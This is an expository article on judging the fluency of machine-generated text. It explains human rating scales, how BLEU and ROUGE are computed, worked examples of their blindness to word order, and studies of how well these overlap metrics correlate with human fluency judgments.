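# Measuring the fluency of generated text without references, and why BLEU and ROUGE fall short

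## Fluency and how people rate it

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text in a human language by a computer program. Examples include machine translation, summarization, chatbots and sentence compression, which shortens a single sentence while keeping its main point. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on open-ended text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Dialogue, translation, summarization and question answering accounted for 78% of them.

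Fluency is one part of the quality of generated text. It is how natural and well-formed a text reads to a competent speaker, apart from whether its content is right. People can judge fluency by reading, but this is slow and costs money, so for two decades researchers have relied on automatic scores that compare the output with a reference, a text that a person has written for the same input.

One input can have several good references. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn give four English versions of one news sentence about a man on his way to a plane for Miami. He "appeared calm" in one and "seemed quite calm" in another, and the rest of the wording also varies. The usual way to compare an output with such references is to count the n-grams they share. The US standards agency NIST (2005), in the rules for its translation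 evaluation, defined an n-gram as a sequence of N tokens, with words and punctuation marks as separate tokens. "The dog slept." thus has four unigrams, including the full stop, three bigrams and two trigrams. Metrics based on shared n-grams are called overlap metrics. The best known are BLEU, the standard choice for translation, and ROUGE, the standard choice for summarization.

How much an output overlaps with other text depends on how the system writes. An extractive system copies words from its input. Given "The city council, which met late on Tuesday, voted to close the old bridge to cars," it might produce "The city council voted to close the old bridge to cars." An abstractive system writes in new words, such as "Drivers will lose the old bridge after a council vote." Extractive output gets most of its fluency from the person who wrote the input, although a bad cut can still ruin a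 sentence. In abstractive output, the system chooses all the words, so there are more possible errors for a fluency score to detect.

### Fluency and its neighbours

Adequacy is how much of the intended meaning a text conveys. Suppose a text is meant to report that the city council voted to close the old bridge to cars. "The city council voted to open the old bridge to cars" is fluent but reverses the decision, while "Council vote for close old bridge to the cars" conveys the decision in broken English. Evaluators often rate fluency and adequacy separately because a single quality score would not distinguish these two failures.

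A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of its language's grammar. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither means anything, but English speakers recognise the first as a sentence and reject the second, so a sentence can be grammatical without making sense. It is harder to say whether the first is also fluent. A rater who takes fluency to mean grammaticality would give it full marks, while one who takes it to mean naturalness would hesitate, since hardly anyone would write it except as an example.

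Ordinary sentences can also be grammatical without being fluent. "The bridge that the council that met on Tuesday closed was old" breaks no rule, but most readers will have to go back to the start of it. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), a catalogue of the qualities for which researchers evaluate language systems, distinguishes grammaticality from fluency by their scales. Grammaticality depends on countable errors, so a text with none is as grammatical as it can be. Fluency has no maximum, because a text that contains nothing disfluent may still improve with a different word or construction.

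Linguists use the term acceptability for how well-formed speakers say a sentence sounds, on a yes/no or graded scale. Grammaticality depends on rules instead, so the nested bridge sentence is grammatical but scores low on acceptability. Of these terms, acceptability is the closest to fluency.

Readability is how easy a text is to read, as measured by formulas such as Flesch Reading Ease that reward short words and short sentences. "The council met. The council voted. The bridge closed." is very readable but not very fluent. Belz and colleagues use text like this, with short sentences and a repetitive structure, to distinguish readability from fluency. Coherence is whether the content is logically connected, so ten fluent sentences on unrelated subjects make an incoherent text.

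### One word for many things

Researchers do not keep to these distinctions. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025), the shorter conference version of the taxonomy, derives 114 standard criteria from 933 evaluations. It opens with three papers from 2020 that all report "fluency". The first defines it only as "judging the question fluency". The second defines it as "grammatical and syntactically well-formed", which is grammaticality. The third defines a fluent text as one that "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic", which is grammaticality plus coherence. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would therefore be fluent under the second definition but not the third.

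*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers from the main NLG conferences of 2000–2019. The papers contained 478 human evaluations, which used 204 different names for the quality being evaluated. After grouping the names by what the raters had actually judged, the researchers found 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" had the most meanings of any name, with 15. That figure is approximate, because just over half of the papers defined none of their criteria. The researchers often had to guess which criterion a paper had used, and they agreed only weakly with one another.

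Newer rating instructions differ just as much. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) defines fluent text as grammatical English and requires raters to treat simple English as equal to complex English. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) ties fluency to ease and naturalness, and penalizes awkward phrasing that might suggest a machine or a non-native speaker. The five-point fluency rubric in *MENLO* (2025) also covers logical flow, abrupt changes of topic and wordiness. *FRABench and UFEval* (2025) treats fluency as part of readability. *Lost in Translation* (2026) applies the term to the language of people who write to a chatbot, and its measurements range from spelling and capitalization to the organization of the text.

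A correct but long-winded answer would get full marks under the first of these schemes and lose points under the *MENLO* rubric. So two papers can both report a gain in fluency but have improved different things. When a criterion's name, its definition and the question put to raters don't match, Belz and colleagues go by the question, because that is what people answered.

### A rating session

Separate fluency ratings go back at least to the machine translation programme of ARPA, the US defence research agency. In 1992 the programme used panels of professional translators, but it was difficult to gather enough of them for a week or more, and harder still to get them to agree. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes the method that replaced the panels. English speakers with no knowledge of the source language judged, sentence by sentence, whether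 a translation read like good English, without seeing a correct translation. In a separate task, they judged how much of the information in a professional translation they could find in the output.

In January 1994, thirty evaluators made an average of 769 judgments each in a single day, after a practice text for each task. Evaluators in their teens and early twenties had to take a ten-minute break in the middle of every task, because they had skipped the most items in earlier rounds. White and colleagues then subtracted 1 from each 1–5 judgment and divided by 4, which gave a score from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores over the sentences of a passage. The French-to-English systems scored between 0.339 and 0.554 for fluency, or roughly 2.4 to 3.2 on the original scale.

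The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which supplies language data for research, refined the method for the NIST evaluations of the 2000s. Callison-Burch and colleagues reproduce its two scales:

| Score | Fluency: how do you judge the fluency of this translation? | Adequacy: how much of the reference's meaning does it express? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Flawless English | All |
| 4 | Good English | Most |
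| 3 | Non-native English | Much |
| 2 | Disfluent English | Little |
| 1 | Incomprehensible | None |

A judge first sees the output alone and scores its fluency, then sees the reference and scores adequacy against it. The order matters because a garbled sentence is easier to follow once the judge knows what it was meant to say. Two judges score each sentence. In 2006 the LDC had each judge score all the systems, so that a judge's strictness would affect every system.

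Two outputs from the 2005 evaluation show how judges used the scale. The source sentence reported that Iran's representative, Kharazi, would boycott a conference. One system produced a sentence containing "Kharazi's statements to the conference because of the Jordanian King Abdullah II", where "statements" has no verb. The judges gave it 3 and 2 for fluency. Another entry, which contained "will not attend the conference because of the statements made by" the king, received 5 and 4. Each sentence got the same marks for adequacy as for fluency, which is unsurprising for the first because it is too garbled to convey its meaning.

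The procedure is still in use. In *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (Markle, Iranmanesh and Wein, 2025), six college students rated English and Chinese sentences from 1 ("Nonsense") to 4 ("Flawless"), again with fluency before adequacy. They also rated the fluency of the human-written reference sentences, which averaged only 3.35 in English and 3.27 in Chinese, perhaps because much of the material was narrative. A system averaging 3.3 would have matched the human writers, so a fluency rating means little unless we know how human text scores under the same instructions.

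Not every rating session is this careful. Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrik's Cube* that human evaluators typically have no specific training, which leaves the exact criteria to their discretion. Yang and colleagues found that the share of papers with any human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the six years they studied, and that fluency became less common as a criterion in dialogue and summarization. They attribute the decline in dialogue to modern language models, which write well enough that fluency ratings distinguish less between them.

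In all of these sessions, people rate fluency without a reference. NIST instructed judges to score fluency independently of the source and of any reference translation. In Belz and colleagues' taxonomy, a human fluency rating needs only the output, while BLEU needs the output and a set of target texts. An overlap metric therefore depends on a text that the fluency rater never saw, and its score drops when a fluent output is worded differently from the reference, even though the rater takes nothing off. Nothing in the human task rules out a reference-free metric, which is computed from the output, sometimes with the input.

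### Comparing a metric with the ratings

To find out whether a metric tracks human ratings, researchers score the same texts both ways and compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. The most common is Pearson's r, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. With human ratings $h_i$, metric scores $m_i$ and their averages $\bar h$ and $\bar m$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

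Suppose four sentences have human ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and metric scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The numerator of Pearson's r is 1.40 and the denominator is 1.58, so r is 0.89. Some papers report R², the square of r, which here is 0.78.

The metric in this example puts the four sentences in exactly the right order, and Pearson's r is below 1 only because the last score jumps. Rank correlation ignores that jump. Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank and computes Pearson's r on the ranks, which gives 1 here. If the metric had swapped the two best sentences, Spearman's correlation would be 0.8. Kendall's correlation compares pairs of sentences. With the same swap, five of the six pairs would be in the right order and one in the wrong order, giving (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Rank correlation is suitable when the only question is which text is better, while Pearson's r is more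 suitable when the size of the difference also matters.

It matters just as much what counts as one point. For a system-level correlation, researchers average the human ratings and the metric scores of each system and correlate the averages. For a sentence-level correlation they compare the scores one sentence at a time. The two can disagree completely, as in this invented case with three systems and two sentences from each:

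| System | Human ratings | Metric scores | Human average | Metric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 0.3, 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | 2, 4 | 0.4, 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 3, 5 | 0.5, 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 |

The averages rise linearly together, so the system-level Pearson correlation is 1. Over the six sentences it is −0.2, because within every system the metric gives the higher score to the worse sentence. A developer could use this metric to choose between A, B and C, but not to catch bad sentences before a reader sees them.

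System-level correlations also tend to be based on few data points. Callison-Burch and colleagues had only seven systems in the 2005 data, so one unusual system could change the correlation a lot. Sentence-level correlations use hundreds of points, but each human score comes from only one or two people, and the resulting noise lowers the correlation even for a good metric.

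## What BLEU and ROUGE compute, and what they miss about fluency

BLEU and ROUGE both count the n-grams that an output shares with its references. They divide that count by different totals and treat word order differently, and these differences determine how much each score can reflect fluency.

### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed BLEU, a "bilingual evaluation understudy" for human judges that developers could run after every change to a translation system. They assumed that a machine translation is better the more it resembles a professional translator's.

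BLEU begins with precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Precision alone is easy to fool. Take the references "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat", and a system that produces "the the the the the the the". Every word occurs in a reference, so precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as often as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, which makes the clipped precision 2/7. For n-grams of length n, over a whole test set:

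$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{s}\sum_{g}\min\big(C_s(g),\,R_s(g)\big)}{\sum_{s}\sum_{g}C_s(g)}$$

Here s runs over the output sentences and g over the distinct n-grams in each. C is the number of times g occurs in s, and R is the most times g occurs in any one reference for s.

BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 to 4, because precision falls steeply as n-grams get longer and the long ones would hardly affect a plain average. A maximum n of 4 gave the best agreement with human judges, although 3 and 5 did about as well.

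Precision also rewards an output for leaving things out. The two-word output "of the" has perfect unigram and bigram precision against any reference that contains those words. The usual remedy is recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, but with several references recall would favour an output that crams in every synonym. Papineni and colleagues used a brevity penalty, BP, instead:

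$$\text{BLEU}=BP\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad BP=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

The total length of the output is c. To get r, BLEU takes the reference closest in length to each output sentence and adds up the lengths of those references. If the output is "of the" and the closest reference has 16 words, BP is e⁻⁷, or about 0.0009. The score lies between 0 and 1, and many papers multiply it by 100. Since the formula multiplies the four precisions, if any one of them is zero, the score is zero. This rarely happens over a large test set, but it often does with single sentences.

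### ROUGE

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, carried the idea over to summaries. The name stands for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation" and covers a family of scores. ROUGE-N divides the matches by the number of n-grams in the reference, where BLEU divides by the number in the output. For one reference:

$$\text{ROUGE-N}=\frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(C(g),\,R(g)\big)}{\sum_{g}R(g)}$$

With several references, Lin computes the score against each and keeps the highest.

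ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and an output of n words:

$$R=\frac{LCS}{m},\qquad P=\frac{LCS}{n},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}$$

The parameter β sets the weight of recall relative to precision, and the two are weighted equally when β = 1. When a summary has several sentences, ROUGE-L compares each reference sentence with all of them and combines the matching words. In Lin's example, a five-word reference sentence scores 4/5, although no summary sentence contains more than three of its words.

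### Why long matches looked like fluency

Papineni and colleagues wrote that an output that uses the same words as the references tends to be adequate, while longer matches "account for fluency". Papineni (2002) repeated the claim in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, but added the condition that the references themselves be fluent. Lin interpreted ROUGE the same way in workshop slides from July 2004, writing that ROUGE-N with n above 1 "estimates the fluency of summaries".

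Single-word matches ignore word order, and *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Lin and Och, 2004) warned that a system tuned to them might produce adequate text that isn't fluent. In one example from the BLEU paper, longer matches separate a good translation from a bad one more sharply. The good translation includes "a guide to action which ensures that the military always obeys", and the bad one has troops "forever hearing the activity guidebook that party direct". Their unigram precisions are 17/18 and 8/14, while their bigram precisions are 10/17 and 1/13. But the bad translation also garbles the meaning, so the example can't show whether the bigrams are detecting poor fluency or poor adequacy.

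ROUGE appeared in 79% of the recent summarization papers surveyed in *References Matter* (Casola et al., 2025), and some papers still treat ROUGE and BLEU as measures of fluency. *Text summarization via global structure awareness* (2026) describes ROUGE-2 as a measure of "local fluency", and *Using Deep Learning to Generate Semantically Correct Hindi Captions* (2026) links fluency to BLEU-4, which uses n-grams of up to four words. The Hindi paper also acknowledges that BLEU often penalizes grammatical errors very little.

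### A broken sentence that scores 0.42

Callison-Burch and colleagues worked through an output from the 2005 NIST evaluation, for the sentence about the man on his way to a plane for Miami, whose name is Orejuela. It starts "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane," and finishes "which will to Miami, Florida." The sentence has no subject at the start and no main verb after "will". It has 18 tokens, and these are its matches against the four references:

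| n | N-grams in the output | Matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 0.20 |

The three unmatched tokens are "when", "taken" and one of the two commas, since no reference has more than one comma. One reference is also 18 tokens long, so there is no brevity penalty. BLEU is (0.83 × 0.59 × 0.31 × 0.20)^(1/4), or about 0.42.

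Very little of that score depends on the order of the sentence. BLEU checks whether an n-gram occurs in a reference, but takes no account of where it stands in the output. We can cut the sentence wherever two neighbouring tokens form a bigram that no reference contains, which leaves eight pieces:

(1) Appeared calm (2) when (3) he was (4) taken (5) to the American plane (6) , (7) which will (8) to Miami, Florida.

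A longer n-gram can match only if every bigram inside it matches, so no matching n-gram runs across a cut. The pieces can therefore change places without losing a single match. In general, a sentence of k tokens has k − 1 neighbouring pairs. If b of these match, there are k − 1 − b cuts and k − b pieces, and the pieces can stand in

$$(k-b)!$$

different orders. Here that is (18 − 10)! = 8! = 40,320, including the original. Putting the pieces in the order 4, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1, 8 gives "taken which will, to the American plane he was when Appeared calm to Miami, Florida." Its BLEU score is also 0.42. Some orders might score higher, if two pieces happen to form a new match where they meet, but none can score lower.

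The number of equivalent orders shrinks as the output approaches a reference. When every bigram matches, b is k − 1 and only one order is left. Callison-Burch and colleagues found sentences from a leading 2005 system with more than 10⁷³ equivalent orders, which requires at least 55 pieces that can be reordered.

"When" and "taken" match nothing in the references, so any other words could also replace them without lowering the score. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggest "black" and "helicopters". An output can even draw its matches from different places in the references. They built one that starts "was being led to the calm as he was would take" and has as many matches of every length as the real output.

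Hovy and Ravichandran (2003) had already made the point with shorter sentences in *Holy and Unholy Grails*. Their reference says that the President frequently makes his vacation in Crawford Texas. Against it, "George Bush often takes a holiday in Crawford Texas" and "holiday often Bush a takes George in Crawford Texas" both get a BLEU score of 0.2627. Each shares only "in Crawford Texas" and the full stop with the reference, so both have precisions of 4/10, 3/9, 2/8 and 1/7 for n-grams of one to four words. In another of their examples, the reference is "In Paris, she and Nicholas said goodbye before she got on the train and ...". Moving "got on the train" to just after the first "she" gives "In Paris, she got on the train and Nicholas said goodbye before she and ...". The result is ungrammatical, but every bigram in it occurs in the reference, so BLEU with n-grams of up to two words is a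 perfect 1. With n-grams of up to four words, it is still about 0.8.

The permutation count proves that BLEU cannot distinguish these sentences. Callison-Burch and colleagues accept that their variants are artificial, and one can object that no real system shuffles its output like this. The harm this limitation does depends on the mistakes that real systems make, which could be serious. Hovy and Ravichandran show a Hindi-to-English output from June 2003 about the bombing of an Air India flight, with phrases such as "that he only that in the plane bomb were kept". Its BLEU score was 73% of the average for human translators.

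### ROUGE on four words

Lin's own example has the reference "police killed the gunman". The first four outputs below are his, and the fifth is a fluent paraphrase.

| Output | Well-formed sentence? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | Yes | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| the gunman kill police | No | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed | No | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
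| gunman the killed police | No | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| officers shot the attacker | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

ROUGE-1 gives full marks to both scrambles that reuse all four words because it is, as *WILSON* (2026) puts it, "blind to grammar and phrase structure". ROUGE-2 is supposed to reflect fluency, but it gives its top score to "the gunman police killed", which has two of the reference's three bigrams, "the gunman" and "police killed". It also gives the first output the same score as the second, which has an agreement error.

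ROUGE-L separates those two, since one shares the three-word subsequence "police the gunman" with the reference and the other shares only "the gunman". Lin credited it with capturing sentence structure for this reason. But it scores "the gunman police killed" twice as high as the paraphrase, and gives the paraphrase the same score as the complete reversal "gunman the killed police". Lin also designed ROUGE-S, which counts pairs of words in the right order with any gap between them. It scores "police kill the gunman" highest, at 0.50, and "the gunman police killed" at 0.33. The paraphrase gets 0, because it shares only the word "the" with the reference.

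BLEU would also give the paraphrase zero, but it would give every other output in the table zero too. A four-word sentence contains only one 4-gram, so changing any word removes the only possible match.

### What a match shows, and what a miss shows

These examples fail in two different ways. A matched 4-gram is some evidence of fluency, since a person wrote those four words in a row and, if the reference is fluent, they fit together. But it doesn't show whether one matched piece fits with the next, and the Orejuela sentence breaks down where the pieces meet.

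A missing match is much weaker evidence of disfluency, because the reference may just use different wording. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of a system's 4-grams are well-formed and that the malformed ones never match a reference. If the system's wording is close to that of the references, so that 90% of its well-formed 4-grams match, only 47% of the misses are well-formed, and a miss is a real warning. If an equally fluent system uses its own wording and only 20% of its well-formed 4-grams match, 88% of the misses are well-formed. That is close to the 90% for all its 4-grams, so a miss is almost no evidence of disfluency.

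The same thing happens with the Orejuela sentence. A system might have written "Orejuela looked relaxed as officers walked him to the US jet bound for Miami." Seven of its 15 tokens match, and two of its 14 bigrams ("him to" and "to the"), but no trigram does, so it scores 0 while the broken sentence scores 0.42. Papineni acknowledged that an output that shares no words with the references gets a BLEU score of 0 "no matter how fluent or grammatical" it is.

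Papineni and colleagues raised this problem in a footnote to their sentence about fluency. A system that produces the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" scores much lower on the longer n-grams if all the references happen to have "economy of East Asia". "East" and "economy" match, but neither bigram does. They replied that BLEU only has to agree with human judgment when averaged over a test corpus. They argued that the effect "cancels out in comparisons between systems" because all systems are scored against the same references, which come from several translators with different styles.

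Papineni and colleagues had some evidence for this. When they kept only one randomly chosen reference for each of the 40 news stories in their test set, the five sets of translations still ranked in the same order. But those five, from two human translators and three much weaker machine systems, were mostly far apart in quality. The argument also assumes that the systems reword about equally often. If one system keeps to the phrasing that translators favour and another doesn't, the second loses points in sentence after sentence. Averaging over a larger corpus removes random errors but not this consistent bias. It also doesn't show whether one particular sentence is fluent, as they said in the same footnote.

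### What more references repair

Collecting more references raises BLEU scores because it gives a reworded output more chances to match. On about 500 sentences, a human translator in the BLEU paper scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four, although the translation, and therefore its fluency, was the same both times. BLEU scores are therefore comparable only when the number of references is the same, and even a competent human translator scores far below 1.

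Extra references also help BLEU distinguish human translations from machine translations. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, used BLEU to score both kinds of translation from Chinese. With one reference, the human translations averaged 28 points out of 100 and the machine translations 16. With three, the averages were 46 and 25, so the gap grew from 12 points to 21.

The same researchers measured how incomplete sets of references are. For 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, annotators wrote alternative English wordings phrase by phrase, and a program combined them. A typical sentence ended up with more than 20 billion translations, after two hours or more of work per annotator. These sets still often lacked a translation that another person had written independently. Turning such a translation into the nearest one in the set took edits amounting to 19% of its length for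 Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of those edits were minor, such as adding or dropping an optional "the" or replacing "that" with "this".

Summaries vary at least as much. Casola and colleagues scored human-written summaries against other people's summaries of the same documents, and the average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 out of 100 on three datasets. When they used a single reference, swapping it for another good one often changed how BLEU or ROUGE ranked the systems. Adding references made the rankings more stable, but on the dataset with the most systems, ROUGE with Lin's best-match rule needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore, which compares word meanings, was with one. Most summarization datasets have only one reference per document.

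More references don't help much if they all share a style. Translators tend to follow the source sentence phrase by phrase, which leaves traces that researchers call translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, commissioned a second professional translation of a German test set and found that using both references made BLEU no better at ranking strong systems. They also listed the 4-grams that the winning system of a 2019 competition shared most often with the standard reference. The most frequent, with 28 matches, was the German for ", he said." Such a match is fluent, but it gives almost no information about the rest of the sentence.

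Additional references can make redundant words harder to detect. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that an output may earn credit for both "carry" from one reference and "take" from another, although both translate the same source word. Papineni and colleagues give a similar example in their argument against recall. The references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", and the output is "I always invariably perpetually do". Each of its five words occurs in at least one reference, so its unigram precision is 5/5. With only the first reference, it would be 3/5.

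## How well overlap scores agree with human fluency ratings

A score that cannot detect shuffled text could still be a useful stand-in for fluency ratings if outputs that share more n-grams with the references also get higher ratings from people. Researchers have tested this since 2002 and found correlations from below zero to 0.99. Much of that spread depends on which systems they compared and whether they compared averages or single sentences.

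### The original validations

Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of their five sets of English translations from Chinese. One of the two human translators was a native English speaker, and the other was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers rated 250 translations, five versions each of 50 sentences, for readability and fluency only, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Ten native Chinese speakers living in the US rated the same translations. The average ratings of the five sets correlated with BLEU at 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

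BLEU agreed best with the judges who considered only fluency. Like BLEU, these judges rated the non-native translator clearly below the native one, but the difference between the Chinese speakers' ratings of the two was not statistically significant.

But these are only five points, and they fall into two clusters. The machine systems had BLEU scores of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the human translators had 0.19 and 0.26. Simply scoring each human translator 1 and each machine 0 would give a correlation of 0.95 with BLEU, so the gap between people and the machine translation of 2002 could account for most of the 0.99 correlation. The evidence that BLEU can detect smaller differences is that it ranked the three machine systems in the same order as the English speakers did, though the speakers' ratings of the best two differed by only 0.11 points.

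Lin validated ROUGE against human scores for content coverage, not fluency. Content coverage means how much of a human-written summary's content the system's summary also contained. The scores came from the 2001–2003 data of the Document Understanding Conference, a summarization evaluation that NIST sponsored. Lin correlated 17 versions of ROUGE with these scores. For 100-word summaries of single documents in 2002, with 14 systems and 295 judged summaries from each, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L both had correlations of 0.99. For 100-word summaries of several documents in 2001, with one reference, the correlations were only 0.55 for ROUGE-2 and 0.49 for ROUGE-L.

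Lin also tried leaving out stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of". On those 2001 multi-document summaries, this raised the correlation of ROUGE-1 from 0.48 to 0.86. Stopwords supply much of the grammar in an English sentence, so a text without them would not be fluent. If a score agrees better with people when it ignores these words, the agreement comes from content.

### The 2005 translation evaluation

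A well-known failure of BLEU comes from NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, where the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. Over seven entries, Callison-Burch and colleagues found an R² of 0.002 between BLEU and average fluency, and 0.14 between BLEU and adequacy.

The two sentences about Kharazi's boycott come from this evaluation. The garbled one, from the system BLEU ranked second, shares 27 unigrams, 20 bigrams, 15 trigrams and ten 4-grams with the references. The good one, from the entry people ranked first, shares about as many, with 24, 19, 15 and 12. The good translation gets no credit for "will not attend" where one reference has "would boycott", or for "interfering" where that reference has "meddling".

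For the top-rated entry, English speakers picked among alternative machine translations of each Arabic phrase and then edited the result. The other six were all phrase-based statistical systems, which assemble a translation from phrase pairs learned from translated text. Their developers trained them on the same corpus, and most tuned them to maximize BLEU. Without the edited entry, R² for fluency rises from 0.002 to 0.742, a correlation of about 0.86. With only six systems, the usual 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.16 to 0.98.

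The edited entry is a very good test of whether BLEU measures fluency, because English speakers had corrected its English and the judges rated the result highly, yet its BLEU score stayed low. One can argue that the entry does not belong in a comparison of machine translation systems, and that 0.742, the figure without it, is therefore fairer. That figure shows that BLEU can rank six systems of one kind, which is useful but much narrower than the claim that BLEU measures fluency.

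Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared three systems without relying on human editing. One was Systran, a rule-based translation program. Another was a phrase-based system trained on the French and English proceedings of the European Parliament, with 14–15 million words in each language. The third was the same kind of system trained on 1/64 of that data, which they picked from several smaller versions because its BLEU score was close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges rated the fluency and adequacy of 300 translated sentences from each system. Systran's ratings were far better than its BLEU score suggested. The ratings appear only as points on a graph, so the size of BLEU's error can only be estimated.

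The references probably explain part of this result. The test sentences also came from the European Parliament, so the statistical systems, unlike Systran, had learned from text in the same style as the references.

### How one system can change a correlation

The jump from 0.002 to 0.742 is possible because Pearson's r gives great weight to points far from the rest. Suppose four systems have fluency ratings of 3.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 3.1, and metric scores of 0.30, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.31. The correlation is 0. Adding a fifth system with a rating of 1.0 changes the correlation to 0.997 if its metric score is 0.10, or to −0.997 if its metric score is 0.50, even though the scores and ratings of the first four systems are still uncorrelated.

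Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for this effect in the 2019 results of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition between translation systems. The human ratings there were for adequacy, but outliers affect a correlation in the same way whatever people are rating. To find the outliers, Mathur and colleagues took the human scores s of all systems for a language pair and computed

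$$\text{MAD}=1.483\times\text{median}\,|s-\text{median}(s)|,\qquad z=\frac{s-\text{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}$$

They removed any system whose z was above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the invented example, the median is 3.0 and the MAD is 0.148, so the fifth system has a z of about −13.5 and the others are within 0.7 of zero. Medians work better than averages here because an extreme system shifts the average and inflates the standard deviation, which can hide that system. The rule uses only human scores. Using metric scores as well might remove systems that the metric had misjudged, which are important evidence about the metric.

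The table gives correlations with human ratings for BLEU and for YiSi-2, a reference-free metric that compares the meaning of the output with that of the source sentence.

| Language pair | Systems (without outliers) | BLEU, all systems | BLEU, without outliers | YiSi-2, all systems | YiSi-2, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 (20) | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 (9) | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
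| Gujarati–English | 11 (10) | 0.83 | 0.97 | −0.57 | 0.82 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11 (10) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

For English–German, YiSi-2 correlates well with human ratings, but removing two outlier systems eliminates the correlation. BLEU's correlation drops less, from near-perfect to 0.81. For Gujarati–English, removing one poor system that most metrics overrated raises the correlation. Mathur and colleagues therefore warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers. Similarly, reporting 0.742 alone for the 2005 evaluation would be as misleading as reporting 0.002 alone.

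BLEU's agreement with human ratings changes with the mix of competing systems. Ehud Reiter's 2018 review of BLEU's validity covered WMT results from 2006 to 2016 for translation between English and German. BLEU hardly changed in that time, but its correlation with human scores was different every year. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the low correlations in most of the years up to 2012 came from strong rule-based systems with low BLEU scores, as with Systran. By 2016 few such systems remained, and statistical systems had mostly overtaken them in the human ratings. A high correlation in one year therefore doesn't guarantee one for a new kind of system.

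Developers usually want to know which of two systems is better. Mathur and colleagues checked 1,362 pairs of systems. When the difference in BLEU was not statistically significant, human raters still favoured one system about half the time. When the difference was significant but under 3 points out of 100, more than half of the pairs had no significant difference in human ratings. Even at 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 to 2 points.

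### Paraphrases and text generated from data

Outside translation, the early results were poor. In 2005, Stent, Marge and Singhai tested several metrics on computer-generated paraphrases of news text. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) give −0.56 as that study's strongest correlation with the quality of the wording. The metric was NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more credit for rarer n-grams. For Aoife Cahill's 2009 study of computer-generated German news sentences, they give −0.64, with ROUGE.

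Taken at face value, these figures mean that sentences closer to the reference were less fluent. For the same two studies, Espinosa, Rajkumar and colleagues (2010), in *Further Meta-Evaluation of Broad-Coverage Surface Realization*, report little correlation with fluency in the first and only weak correlations in the second. The accounts differ partly because Novikova and colleagues list only the strongest result from each study. The sign also depends on the rating scale, because a good metric correlates negatively with ratings that give the best sentence rank 1. The minus signs are therefore weak evidence that greater overlap goes with lower fluency, but neither study gives much reason to use overlap as a measure of fluency.

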